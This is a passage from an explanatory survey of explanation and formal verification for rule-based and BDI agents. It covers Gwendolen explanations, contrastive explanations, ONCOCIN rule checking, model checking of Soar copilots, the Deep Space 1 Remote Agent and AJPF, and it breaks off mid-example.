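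ICEE took snapshots of a running system. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues recorded the whole run as a sequence of events and worked backwards from the action the user asked about. Their agents used Gwendolen, a BDI language that also supports model checking. Earlier work by Koeman had found that storing only the changes to an agent's beliefs and goals is enough to reconstruct its state at any point, with much less overhead than saving the full state each time. The new system also recorded which plans the agent considered and selected.

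The program answers each question by looking for the most recent earlier event that accounts for the one in question:

| Why did the agent … | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| perform this action? | the selection of a plan that contained the action |
| select this plan? | the event that triggered the plan, and the agent's belief that the plan's condition held |
| have this goal? | a plan that told the agent to adopt the goal, or the goals it started with |
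| hold this belief? | a perception, a plan that added the belief, or the beliefs it started with |

One answer can lead to another question, so the program could follow the chain back to the start of the run. Koeman and colleagues thought most users would not want this, so by default the explanation stops after giving the reason for selecting the plan. The user can click on any belief in the explanation to go further. They also left out the success of earlier steps in the plan, because users would not normally think of this as a reason.

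Gwendolen agents can work on several intentions at once, switching between them from step to step, and this complicates the search. In the following invented run, a firefighter has two reasons to call its commander:

| Step | Intention | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The firefighter sees an injured person. |
| 2 | 1 | It selects the plan "call the commander, then carry the person out". |
| 3 | 2 | It notices that its air supply is low. |
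| 4 | 2 | It selects the plan "call the commander, then leave". |
| 5 | 1 | It calls the commander. |

The firefighter made the call as part of the rescue. But the most recent plan that contains the call is the one at step 4, and an explanation based on that plan would give the air supply as the reason. Koeman and colleagues therefore gave each intention a number and had the program look only at events with the same number, which leads it to step 2.

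To produce readable answers, the program uses a dictionary that someone writes for each application. For a drone that inspects oil rigs, for example, the dictionary turned a piece of code into the phrase "enact route2 with target t2". The drone's developers said the explanations would be useful to its operators, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations with operators.

The method can leave out part of the reason for a choice. By default, when several plans are suitable, a Gwendolen agent chooses the one that comes first in the program. The explanation shows that the chosen plan's condition held, but another plan's condition may have held too, and the agent may have passed it over only because it came later in the program. The order of MYCIN's rules left the same kind of gap in its explanations. To find the gap, a user would have to ask why the agent did not choose the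 other plan, and Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for future work.

### Why this action instead of that one?

The firefighter's explanation for climbing through the window has a similar gap. "The back window was open" is true, but a trainee who asks about the window probably wants to know what was wrong with the front door. Questions of the form "why X instead of Y?" are called contrastive, and Y is called the foil.

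The program in Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) starts with the full explanation of X and removes whatever does not help to explain why the agent chose X over the foil. As well as goals and beliefs, its explanations include preferences, which Winikoff calls "valuings". People commonly cite all three when they explain deliberate actions, according to research by the psychologist Bertram Malle.

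His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available, and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts. To answer a contrastive question, the program finds the fork, which is the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both the action and the foil. It then does the following:

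1. It removes the goals above both actions, and the conditions on those goals, because they apply equally to both.
2. It removes the requirements of any earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about X found nothing surprising before it.
3. It removes beliefs and preferences about choices higher up than the fork.
4. It keeps what remains, including the requirements of X itself and the reasons for the choice at the fork.

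The result depends heavily on the foil. Winikoff works through the question about a colleague's card, and the last column below applies his definitions to the shop:

| Part of the full answer | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card? | Kept if the foil is the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had its own card. | yes | yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | yes | yes |
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen. | no | yes |
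| A staff card was available. | no | yes |
| Ann was not in her office. | no | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | no | yes |

When the foil is the colleague's card, the fork is the choice between two cards, and the filter cuts the answer from six parts to two. The filter removes nothing when the foil is the shop, because the fork is then the choice of where to get coffee, at the top of the tree. The user is even told that Ann was out, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

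Users often don't name a foil. The program then considers every valid foil and keeps any part of the answer that it would keep for at least one of them. A valid foil is an action the agent did not take but could have taken first if it had chosen differently at some fork. In the coffee example, the shop is a valid foil, so a user who doesn't name one gets all six parts.

Winikoff compared the lengths of the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil in 1,000 randomly generated goal trees of at least 20 nodes each. Once the full answer had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. This is a strong result for large agents, provided the foil is the one the user has in mind. In Winikoff's example, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. If the program uses tossing the pancake as the foil, its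 answer is that the robot had a spatula. It leaves out that the first side was ready, which is what a user would need to know if they wondered why the robot didn't wait longer. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the foil. He also tested the answers with people.

The preferences in these answers also need careful interpretation. If the agent did not take an available option, the program usually infers that the agent preferred the one it took. This is reasonable if the agent compared the options. If it took the first suitable plan in its program, as Gwendolen agents do by default, the inferred preference only reflects the order in which someone wrote the plans. Winikoff uses a separate type of goal for choices that follow a fixed order, and the program infers no preference for these, but the designer has to label the goal correctly. Designers can also record what each option is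 worth to the agent, so that the program can explain why the agent preferred one.

A foil must also be in the tree. If a trainee asks why the firefighter didn't wait for a second fire engine, and the designer never considered waiting, the firefighter has no reason to give. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page by the developers of the BDI language GOAL, points out that the answer to a "why not" question may depend on why the designers rejected an alternative, which the agent doesn't know. Someone would have to record those reasons separately, as Haynes and his colleagues proposed.

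### Goal-based explanation beside learned perception

In these examples the agent's beliefs arrive in a form it can use, such as "the door is clear". A robot has to get them from cameras and other sensors, often using a neural network. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a way to combine this kind of perception with a symbolic agent. They had not built the system when they wrote the paper, which dates from October 2022 and appeared as a preprint in June 2026.

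In one design, a BDI agent makes the important decisions, and machine learning handles only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. Software turns the sensor data into statements that the agent can hold as beliefs. A separate explainer receives copies of the raw data, the beliefs, and the plans that the beliefs triggered. Any part of the robot that worked without reporting to the agent and the explainer would be difficult to explain.

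Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measuring radiation and keeping a set distance from the steel drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why it went to C instead of B, the explainer can reply that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It can also display the image so the operator can check.

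An inspector may ask about something the rover has not done, such as why it can't go to waypoint X. To answer, the explainer would have the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, much as Debrief reran decisions with the pilot disconnected from the simulator. The agent would find that X is too close to a drum, and the explainer would report this. An inspector could test the safety rules this way before the rover entered the store, although the agent would have to be modified to allow such dry runs.

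The explainer can trace the rover's decision back to the belief that there was an obstacle, and trace that belief to the image. But if a neural network produced the belief from the image, the explainer cannot show how. If the network misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, for example, the explainer would correctly report that the rover changed course because it believed something was in the way, and the operator could see from the image that nothing was. The explainer could not identify what in the image caused the error, because the network has no goals or plans for it to read.

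It is harder to notice when the network misses something. If the network fails to recognise a drum and the rover hits it, the agent never had a belief about that drum. When asked why it drove on, the rover could correctly report that its goal was to reach the next waypoint and that it had no belief about an obstacle. SHRDLU had complete information about its blocks, so it could treat a gap in its records as proof that nothing had happened. The rover's records are complete only for what its sensors and network reported, so an operator investigating the collision would have to look for the drum in the stored images.

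## Verifying agents written as rules

An explanation usually concerns something an agent has already done, whereas verification should happen before the agent is used. Readable rules also help with verification, because a program can search them for faults without running the agent.

### Checking rules in a table

ONCOCIN, a Stanford system, advised physicians on treating cancer patients who were taking part in trials of new therapies. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that checked its rules. They pointed out that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. Their checker could also work before the rest of the system was ready to run. It looked for four faults:

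- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a result, but no rule provides one.

The checker first grouped the rules, for example putting together all the rules for the dose of one drug in one drug combination. For each group, it listed the conditions the rules mentioned, made a table of every combination of those conditions' values, and noted which rules applied to each.

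In an invented example with two conditions and three rules, a simulated fighter pilot puts a "hostile" mark in its working memory when it identifies an enemy.

- Rule 1: if there is a contact on the radar, identify it.
- Rule 2: if there is a contact and a hostile mark, fire.
- Rule 3: if there is no contact and no hostile mark, patrol.

| Contact? | Hostile mark? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
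| yes | yes | 1 (identify) and 2 (fire) | conflict |
| yes | no | 1 (identify) | none |
| no | yes | none | missing rule |
| no | no | 3 (patrol) | none |

A programmer could repair both faults by limiting Rule 1 to situations without a hostile mark and removing the second condition from Rule 3. Exactly one rule would then apply in each row.

With *n* yes-or-no conditions, the table has 2 to the power *n* rows, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows and twenty give more than a million. Sorting the rules into groups kept ONCOCIN's tables small. In one example, seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan used three conditions, so the table had eight rows. The checker found one conflict, one redundancy and two missing rules.

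An expert had to decide which of the checker's findings mattered, because Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflicts as certain errors. A missing rule, for example, may concern a combination that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. In a 1984 version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, they reported that the checker had found missing rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It had also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. They did not count these errors, so it is unclear how much the checker improved ONCOCIN's advice.

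Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for an expert system at Lockheed. CHECK also searched for unnecessary conditions and for circular chains of rules, such as one rule that concludes B from A and another that concludes A from B.

### What a rule table leaves out

ONCOCIN's rules suited this kind of check because every value was certain, and once a rule had determined a value, the system tried no other rules for it. In a Soar agent, by contrast, several rules may propose different operators in the same situation, and preferences decide between them, so two rules that conflict in a table may be working as intended. If no rule proposes an operator, the agent reaches an impasse and may resolve it in a subgoal.

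A table also treats each combination of facts separately, whereas an agent moves from one combination to another as its actions and outside events change the facts. The repaired pilot will sometimes shoot at a friendly aircraft, even though its table has no gaps or conflicts. To find out why, a checker has to follow the pilot through a sequence of situations.

The specification also has to cover sequences of steps. In *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models* (2004), Mili, MacKlem and colleagues wrote that developers validated programs that imitate human problem-solving only by extensive testing. They argued that specifying what must be true before and after a task is not enough for these programs. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player must move three disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller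 one. A description of the starting and final positions would not rule out moves that break these rules along the way.

Their specifications therefore consist of patterns and conflicts. A pattern is a sequence of events that the program must complete once it has begun, such as removing a disk from a peg and later placing it on one. A conflict, which means something different here than in ONCOCIN, is a sequence that must never occur, such as removing a disk and then doing anything other than placing it. For a fighter pilot, firing at an aircraft before identifying it would be a conflict. Mili and colleagues kept the rules of the task separate from requirements for human-like behaviour, such as realistic timing and errors, so developers could verify the rules even if they could only test the other requirements.

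### Describing Soar in Z

A verifier must know exactly how the architecture runs its rules before it can work out which sequences are possible. In January 1990, researchers began to rewrite Soar and found that their main obstacle was understanding its details. The existing papers and manual were out of date and in places inconsistent with the program. Milnes, Pelton and colleagues therefore described the sixth version of Soar in Z, a notation based on set theory, in *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (1992). Their description is over 200 pages long and covers the whole architecture, including chunking.

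Z describes an operation as a relation between the state before it and the state after it. A prime (′) marks a value after the operation. Here is an invented and much simplified description of how Soar selects an operator:

phase = decide ∧ o ∈ best ∧ selected′ = o ∧ phase′ = apply

Milnes and colleagues used relations in Z to describe how Soar chooses between equally preferred operators. If Soar is in its decision phase and o is one of the best operators, their formula allows Soar to select o and move on to applying it. If two operators tie for best, Soar can select either.

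Readers could find precise answers to questions about Soar in the specification, and writing it clarified many details even for the architecture's founders. Programs could check it for syntax and type errors. In principle, someone could also have used it to prove general facts about the architecture, for example that Soar never selects an operator that a rule has rejected.

However, a computer could not run the specification, which made it slow to debug. Laird (2005), in *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning within Soar*, pointed out that this also made it impossible to check whether the specification matched Soar's code, so a proof based on it might not have been true of the actual program. The specification also described only the machinery that all Soar agents share. To prove that a particular pilot never fires at a friend,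 a verifier would have had to add the pilot's own rules and a description of the world around it.

Laird's group had just begun writing a replacement in a specification language that computers can run. They planned to run it alongside Soar and compare the results. This would be testing rather than proof, but the work had already revealed a few details of the code that might not fit the theory.

Milnes and colleagues had hoped for a more abstract specification, but left it to later researchers. The Common Model of Cognition is closer to what they wanted. Laird describes it as an abstract specification drawn from Soar and two other architectures, ACT-R and Sigma. In 2025, he and three colleagues proposed extending it to metacognition, an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning. The model outlines what human-like architectures have in common, so it is too general to determine what a given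 set of rules will do.

### How model checking finds a fault

Model checking can test whether a particular agent has a property it should have. Given a model of the agent and its surroundings, a model checker searches every reachable state for a violation of that property. If it finds one, it reports the sequence of states that led there, called a counterexample. Engineers had applied the technique to a spacecraft controller and to BDI agents before others tried it on Soar.

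After the repairs, the fighter pilot has these three rules:

1. If there is a contact and no hostile mark, identify the contact, and add a hostile mark if it is an enemy.
2. If there is a contact and a hostile mark, fire.
3. If there is no contact, patrol.

The model also needs assumptions about the world. Suppose that only one aircraft appears at a time, that an enemy stays until the pilot shoots it down, that every shot hits, and that a friendly aircraft flies away once the pilot has identified it. The radar can show nothing, an enemy or a friend, and the hostile mark can be present or absent, so the model has six states:

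| State | On the radar | Hostile mark? | What the pilot does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | no | patrols | A, B, C |
| B | enemy | no | identifies it | D |
| C | friend | no | identifies it | A |
| D | enemy | yes | fires | E |
| E | nothing | yes | patrols | D, E, F |
| F | friend | yes | fires | E |

The property is that the pilot never fires at a friend. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is

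G ¬(radar = friend ∧ action = fire)

where G means "at every point in every run" and ¬ means "not".

The model checker starts at A, from which the model can reach B and C in one step. C leads only back to A, while B leads to D, D to E, and E to F. In state F the pilot fires at a friend, so the property fails, and the model checker reports the counterexample

A → B → D → E → F

The pilot sees an enemy, marks it as hostile and shoots it down, but the mark stays in working memory. When a friendly aircraft appears, the pilot finds a contact and the leftover hostile mark, and fires. Tests that ended after the first enemy would not have revealed this error.

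The programmer can correct the fault by making Rule 2 remove the mark when the pilot fires. State D then leads to A, and the pilot can never reach E or F. The model checker searches the four remaining states and finds no violation, which proves the property for this model. But the proof depends on the model's assumptions about the world. If an enemy could escape after the pilot had marked it, the mark would stay in place and the pilot could reach E and F again.

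The number of states grows as quickly as the number of rows in a rule table, which is called state explosion. A pilot that kept track of ten such aircraft separately could have up to 6^10 states, or about 60 million. An altitude or a speed has too many possible values to list. Developers can reduce the problem by grouping numbers into ranges, such as "in range" and "out of range". Some model checkers also use formulas that each represent many states at once.

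### Translating Soar agents into models

Writing a model by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the aerospace company Rockwell Collins developed ways to translate Soar agents into models automatically. They first used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with time limits. *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* presents this approach as a way to verify agents that work with people on missions.

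In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues applied the approach to an agent that works through a pilot's checklists. They wanted to show that the agent starts checking by a certain step, checks every item, and finishes within a set range of steps. In UPPAAL's notation, A<> p means that p eventually becomes true in every run. For example, p could be "the agent has checked every item".

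Some features of Soar were hard to translate. A rule such as "if a contact is hostile, intercept it" can match any contact, and Soar determines which one only when the agent runs. Facts in working memory can also point to other facts, and both can appear or disappear during a run. The team listed these matches and pointers as remaining problems.

Some of the same researchers later modelled a copilot that helps a human pilot during a take-off in which an engine may fail. In a further project, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built a Soar copilot for short passenger flights over cities and wrote a program to translate it for nuXmv, a model checker that can handle whole and real numbers as well as symbols (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021). The copilot helps with take-off and landing, warns the pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable, and suggests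 other landing sites if the pilot has to abort a landing, but the pilot makes the final decisions.

One of the copilot's rules proposes the operator "takeoff" if the current task is take-off, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. The translator turns this into a statement that the next operator will be "takeoff" if these conditions hold. The main parts of the translation are:

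| In the Soar agent | In the nuXmv model |
|---|---|
| a fact in working memory, such as the throttle setting | a variable with a fixed name and type |
| the selected operator | a variable that contains the operator's name |
| the decision cycle | a "start" phase, which looks for an operator whose conditions hold, and a "run" phase, which applies it |
| preferences | an ordered list of operators, from which the model takes the first that fits |

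A state of the model is therefore one set of values for all these variables.

The ordered list leaves out some of Soar's behaviour. The translator recognises only operators with priority, which go at the top of the list, and operators without it, whereas Soar has a wider range of preferences. Suppose an agent's rules propose "turn left" and "turn right" without preferring either, and Soar chooses at random. The model would always take the turn listed first. If only the other turn led to a collision, the model checker would miss the collision. The Z specification had allowed for both choices. The translator's published algorithm also has no step for subgoals or for rules that the agent learns.

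### What the checks found in the copilot

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries about the unreliable sensor and 26 about the aborted landing. Some checked single values, for example that the throttle setting never exceeds 1.0. Others checked sequences, for example that if the GPS error exceeds its limit, the copilot must eventually record that the sensor is unreliable. The researchers also proved that the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

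The model included a template, based on a flight simulator, for how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without it, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The first is an error in the model, but the second may not be, because GPS reception can fail and return as an aircraft flies between tall buildings. Excluding impossible events makes the results more useful, but if the template excludes an event that can happen, the proof does not cover that event.

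Combining simulation with formal checks at several levels revealed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements, and one in the assumptions about the human pilot. One design error was that the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which allowed the throttle to exceed its maximum. A table like ONCOCIN's could have shown this gap as a row without a rule.

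Another design error shows why the choice of properties matters. The copilot did not check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable, so it could switch to a second faulty sensor and still satisfy the property about changing sensors, which requires a fault and the pilot's agreement. The researchers noticed this when they compared the copilot with a separate model of how it and the pilot should work together.

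In that separate model, they had proved that the team would behave safely if the copilot and the pilot each met certain requirements, such as the pilot always responding to a warning about a sensor. They left late or missing responses for future work, although a copilot may be most useful when the pilot is too busy to respond. Some of the copilot's requirements also had no exact equivalent in nuXmv, so they checked the closest properties they could express, which did not fully establish what the team's safety proof assumed.

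An error in the model can also make a faulty agent seem correct. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a value is a number or a symbol, so the translator has to infer it. When the translated model had the wrong type for the air brake, properties passed that should have failed. This can happen when a mistake leaves a model with no possible runs, because any statement about all its runs is then trivially true. A verifier can guard against this by including properties known to be false and checking that they fail.

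### When the agent learns new rules

A proof applies only to the rules that were in the model. If Soar later learns a chunk, the agent has a rule that the model checker never examined, and that rule may be too general.

Even a chunk that always gives the right answer can violate a specification. Suppose a copilot must compare three sensors before it recommends one, and it does this in a subgoal. Once it has learned a chunk, it can go straight from the readings to the same recommendation without a separate comparison step, so a property that requires this step will fail. Similarly, an agent that must finish a checklist within a range of steps might finish too early.

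Reinforcement learning adjusts Soar's numeric preferences, so it can change which operator an agent selects without adding rules. The nuXmv translation could not represent such a change.

Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues proposed that the agent should learn before it goes into use. One agent would use reinforcement learning to find the best path through a checklist and turn that path into new Soar rules. The researchers would then verify the rules before a second agent used them in operation. This keeps unverified rules out of the cockpit only if the second agent does not learn. An agent could instead check each new rule during a mission, but the check might take longer than the agent had to decide.

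People no longer have to write Soar rules by hand. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write the rules from a description in ordinary language. Soar then ran them, and a second language model used a record of the run to suggest improvements. The test problem was to measure out an exact amount of water, such as 1 litre using 5-litre and 3-litre jugs. The system produced working rules more than 86 per cent of the time. It also found rules that solved the problem in, on average, about twice the minimum number of decision cycles, which was roughly a thousandth of the number the baseline methods needed.

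These results come from running the rules, so they show that the rules worked in the cases tried. A full check would be easy for the water jugs, because a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug holding whole litres have only 24 combinations of contents, and a model checker could search them all. It could also give the language models any counterexample it found, as a precise description of what went wrong. A copilot has far more states, and its developers would still have to decide which properties to check. If a language model wrote the properties as well as the rules, it could leave the same case out of both, and the check would pass.

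## Verifying a spacecraft controller and BDI agents

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called the Remote Agent control of the space probe Deep Space 1. Ground teams normally control a probe by sending it detailed lists of timed commands. The Remote Agent instead received goals and worked out the commands itself. Its planner turned the goals into a flexible plan, its Executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone detected failures and suggested how to recover from them. Two years before the flight, NASA researchers had applied model checking to part of the Executive.

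### What SPIN found in the Executive

The Executive ran many tasks at once, and one task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. A task therefore had to lock any property it needed to achieve, such as "camera on", in a shared lock table. A database recorded which properties actually held on the spacecraft. A background task called the daemon compared the table with the database, then slept until one of them changed. If a property failed after a task had achieved it, every task that relied on that property had to stop.

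In April and May 1997, the researchers modelled this code for the model checker SPIN. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) documents the work, and *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) also covers later events. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines in SPIN's modelling language, with only a few tasks and properties. This took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN took at most 20 seconds to search a version of the model, which typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

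The researchers checked two properties:

- Release: a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- Abort: if a locked property fails, all the tasks that rely on it eventually stop.

They wrote the abort property as

□(property_broken ⇒ ◇tasks_informed)

where □ means "at every point in every run" (the G of the previous section) and ◇ means "eventually".

They found five errors. One violated the release property. The daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not the release itself. Three errors violated the abort property, and the fifth merely made the program run some code twice.

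One of the three abort errors concerned how the daemon went to sleep. Each event had a counter, and the daemon went to sleep if no counter had changed while it was busy. But a property could fail after this check but before the daemon went to sleep. The daemon then missed the failure, and the tasks that relied on the property carried on. The researchers suggested putting both steps in a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

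The Executive's programmers said that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. The researchers had informally simplified the code into a model, without proving that the model preserved the code's errors, so they may have missed some. All the errors they found in the model were also in the Lisp code.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent's own team relied on testing. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) started from the planned mission and varied its goals, faults and timing, as they describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The most realistic test equipment was so slow and in such demand that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the machines. They ran most tests on simpler equipment, where they found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months.

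The Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. By 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it had achieved about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives, but it had failed to carry out a command. The Executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The team ended the run and found the cause that afternoon. On Friday, they completed the remaining objectives in a new six-hour run. They had written a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it to the spacecraft because it had received little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

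The cause was a deadlock between two tasks that took turns to signal each other. In simplified form, it happened like this:

| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds no new signal and decides to wait | |
| 2 | | sends a signal, which wakes nobody because Task 1 is not yet asleep |
| 3 | | finds no new signal and goes to sleep |
| 4 | goes to sleep | |

Each task was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send. If Task 2 had sent its signal slightly earlier or later, the deadlock would not have occurred. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced it.

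This was the same mistake that SPIN had found in the daemon two years earlier, a check and a wait without a critical section around them. The new error was in another part of the Executive, which programmers had written after the 1997 analysis ended. Havelund and colleagues add that the analysis was meant to evaluate model checking, and that they had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole Executive.

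A model checker's results apply only to the code that was modelled. But an error in one part of a system is a reason to look for the same error elsewhere, which takes much less work than modelling the whole system. In this case, programmers could have searched the new code for every place where a task checked a counter and then waited.

After the failure, NASA's verification researchers tried to find the error themselves over a weekend. They had the source code and knew only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the Executive. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another group modelled those lines in Java without being told what looked wrong. A new tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock. However, people in both groups had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error. The exercise shows that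 a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but is weaker evidence that the checker would have found the error unaided.

### Statements about beliefs, goals and intentions

The Remote Agent's errors could have occurred in any program that runs several tasks at once. To check whether an agent makes sensible decisions, a verifier also needs to describe what the agent knows and what it is trying to do.

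In *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993), Rao and Georgeff proposed verifying such descriptions of BDI agents. Their logics add operators for beliefs, desires and intentions to temporal logic. For example, B*p* means that the agent believes *p*, and I*p* means that it intends *p*. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give an example of a statement that combines them:

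B(*p* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬I*p*

In words, if the agent believes that *p* would eventually lead to something bad, it never intends *p*.

In this kind of logic, an agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every world the agent considers possible. Each world has a past and branching futures. Desires and intentions have their own sets of worlds, so an agent can believe that a collision is possible without wanting one. To check whether an agent believes *p* at a given moment, a program tests *p* in each world the agent considers possible at that moment.

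Rao and Georgeff showed that a program could check a model against one of their logics in linear time, and against another in polynomial time. They considered this encouraging for practical use. But the model can grow exponentially with the number of facts in it. Someone also has to construct the model's sets of possible worlds, because a BDI program contains a list of beliefs and plans instead.

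### From AgentSpeak to AJPF

Later researchers started from the agent's program. Rao had designed AgentSpeak, an early BDI programming language. In 2003, a group that included Michael Fisher began to translate AgentSpeak programs into forms that existing model checkers could read, either SPIN or a newer version of Java PathFinder. To reduce the number of states, they left out parts of the program that did not affect the property they were checking. They tried this on a program for an autonomous Mars rover.

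With this approach, each new agent language needs its own translator, and a mistake in the translator can invalidate the result. Louise Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues avoided this with AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents. AJPF extends the newer version of Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores every possible execution. Most BDI languages run on top of Java. The researchers wrote a toolkit for building interpreters for such languages, and AJPF can check any agent that runs on one of these interpreters. It checks the program that will make the decisions, but the result still depends on the interpreter being correct.

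In AJPF, B*p* means that *p* is among the agent's stored beliefs, G*p* means that *p* is one of its goals, and I*p* means that *p* is one of its intentions. A*p* means that the agent performs the action *p*.

Suppose that an unmanned aircraft should always try to avoid a collision. In words, whenever the agent believes that a collision is near, it eventually turns right. In AJPF's notation, this is

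□(B collision_near ⇒ ◇A turn_right)

In this invented example, the agent has one plan to turn right if a collision is near and another to return to its route if it is off course. When both apply, it uses the one that comes first in its program.

| Collision near? | Off course? | Action if the collision plan comes first | Action if the route plan comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | flies on | flies on |
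| no | yes | returns to its route | returns to its route |
| yes | no | turns right | turns right |
| yes | yes | turns right | returns to its route |

At each step, AJPF tries all four combinations of beliefs, in every possible order. The property holds if the collision plan comes first. If the route plan comes first, AJPF can find a counterexample, a run in which the agent holds both beliefs once, returns to its route without turning right, and never again believes that a collision is near, so it never turns right. Dennis notes in a later paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, that AJPF typically finds errors of this kind, in which the programmer has set the wrong priorities for events that happen together.

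"Eventually" in this property sets no time limit, so an aircraft that turned right a minute after the collision warning would still satisfy it. AJPF's notation cannot express deadlines, so a verifier who needs to check one has to use another tool.

Fisher and colleagues took their properties for an unmanned aircraft from Britain's Rules of the Air. Under these rules, pilots must turn right when two aircraft approach head-on, and must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless instructed otherwise. Read literally, the two rules conflict if aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formal version of the aerodrome rule applies only to turns made for navigation, which seems to remove the conflict. Fisher and colleagues mention that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves, but they do not discuss this one.

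They also tried to prove that a satellite would eventually return to its planned path after a fault. The proof failed because the satellite could try to move to two places at once if a message told it to go somewhere else while it was recovering. This was one of several bugs they found through failed proofs.

### Checking a cruise control

Dennis reports figures for a simple cruise control. The agent receives up to four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The property was

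□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

If the car ever believes that it is safe, then from that point on it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking, so it cannot go on forever with neither belief.

Dennis first let the four facts appear in any combination at every step. She then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. By a simple count, these assumptions reduce the possible combinations from 16 to 10.

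| Assumptions about the driver | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| accelerates only when safe, and never presses both pedals | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

SPIN had searched up to 200,000 states of the Remote Agent model in seconds. The comparison is rough because the two tools count different kinds of state, but Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) confirm in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that checking a program directly is usually much slower than checking a model of it. By checking the program directly, the researchers avoid weeks of modelling by hand and the risk of leaving an error out of the model.

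The assumptions save time, but the proof no longer covers a driver who breaks them. Dennis therefore used the same description of the driver to generate a monitor, a program that detects violations while the car is in use. To test the monitor, her team removed the part of the agent that stopped drivers from accelerating when it was unsafe. The changed agent failed the check without assumptions but still passed with them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly reported that the driver had broken an assumption. The car could then hand control to a person or go into a safe mode, although the monitor does not determine which.

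### Correct choices and true beliefs

AJPF's main limitation is that its proofs cover what an agent chooses, given its beliefs. They do not establish that the beliefs are true. An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□B¬bad

so that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They also describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is a weaker requirement. An agent without any information would meet the weaker one, because it would have no beliefs about danger at all.

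A search robot in a collapsed building illustrates the gap. Fisher and colleagues verified that

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

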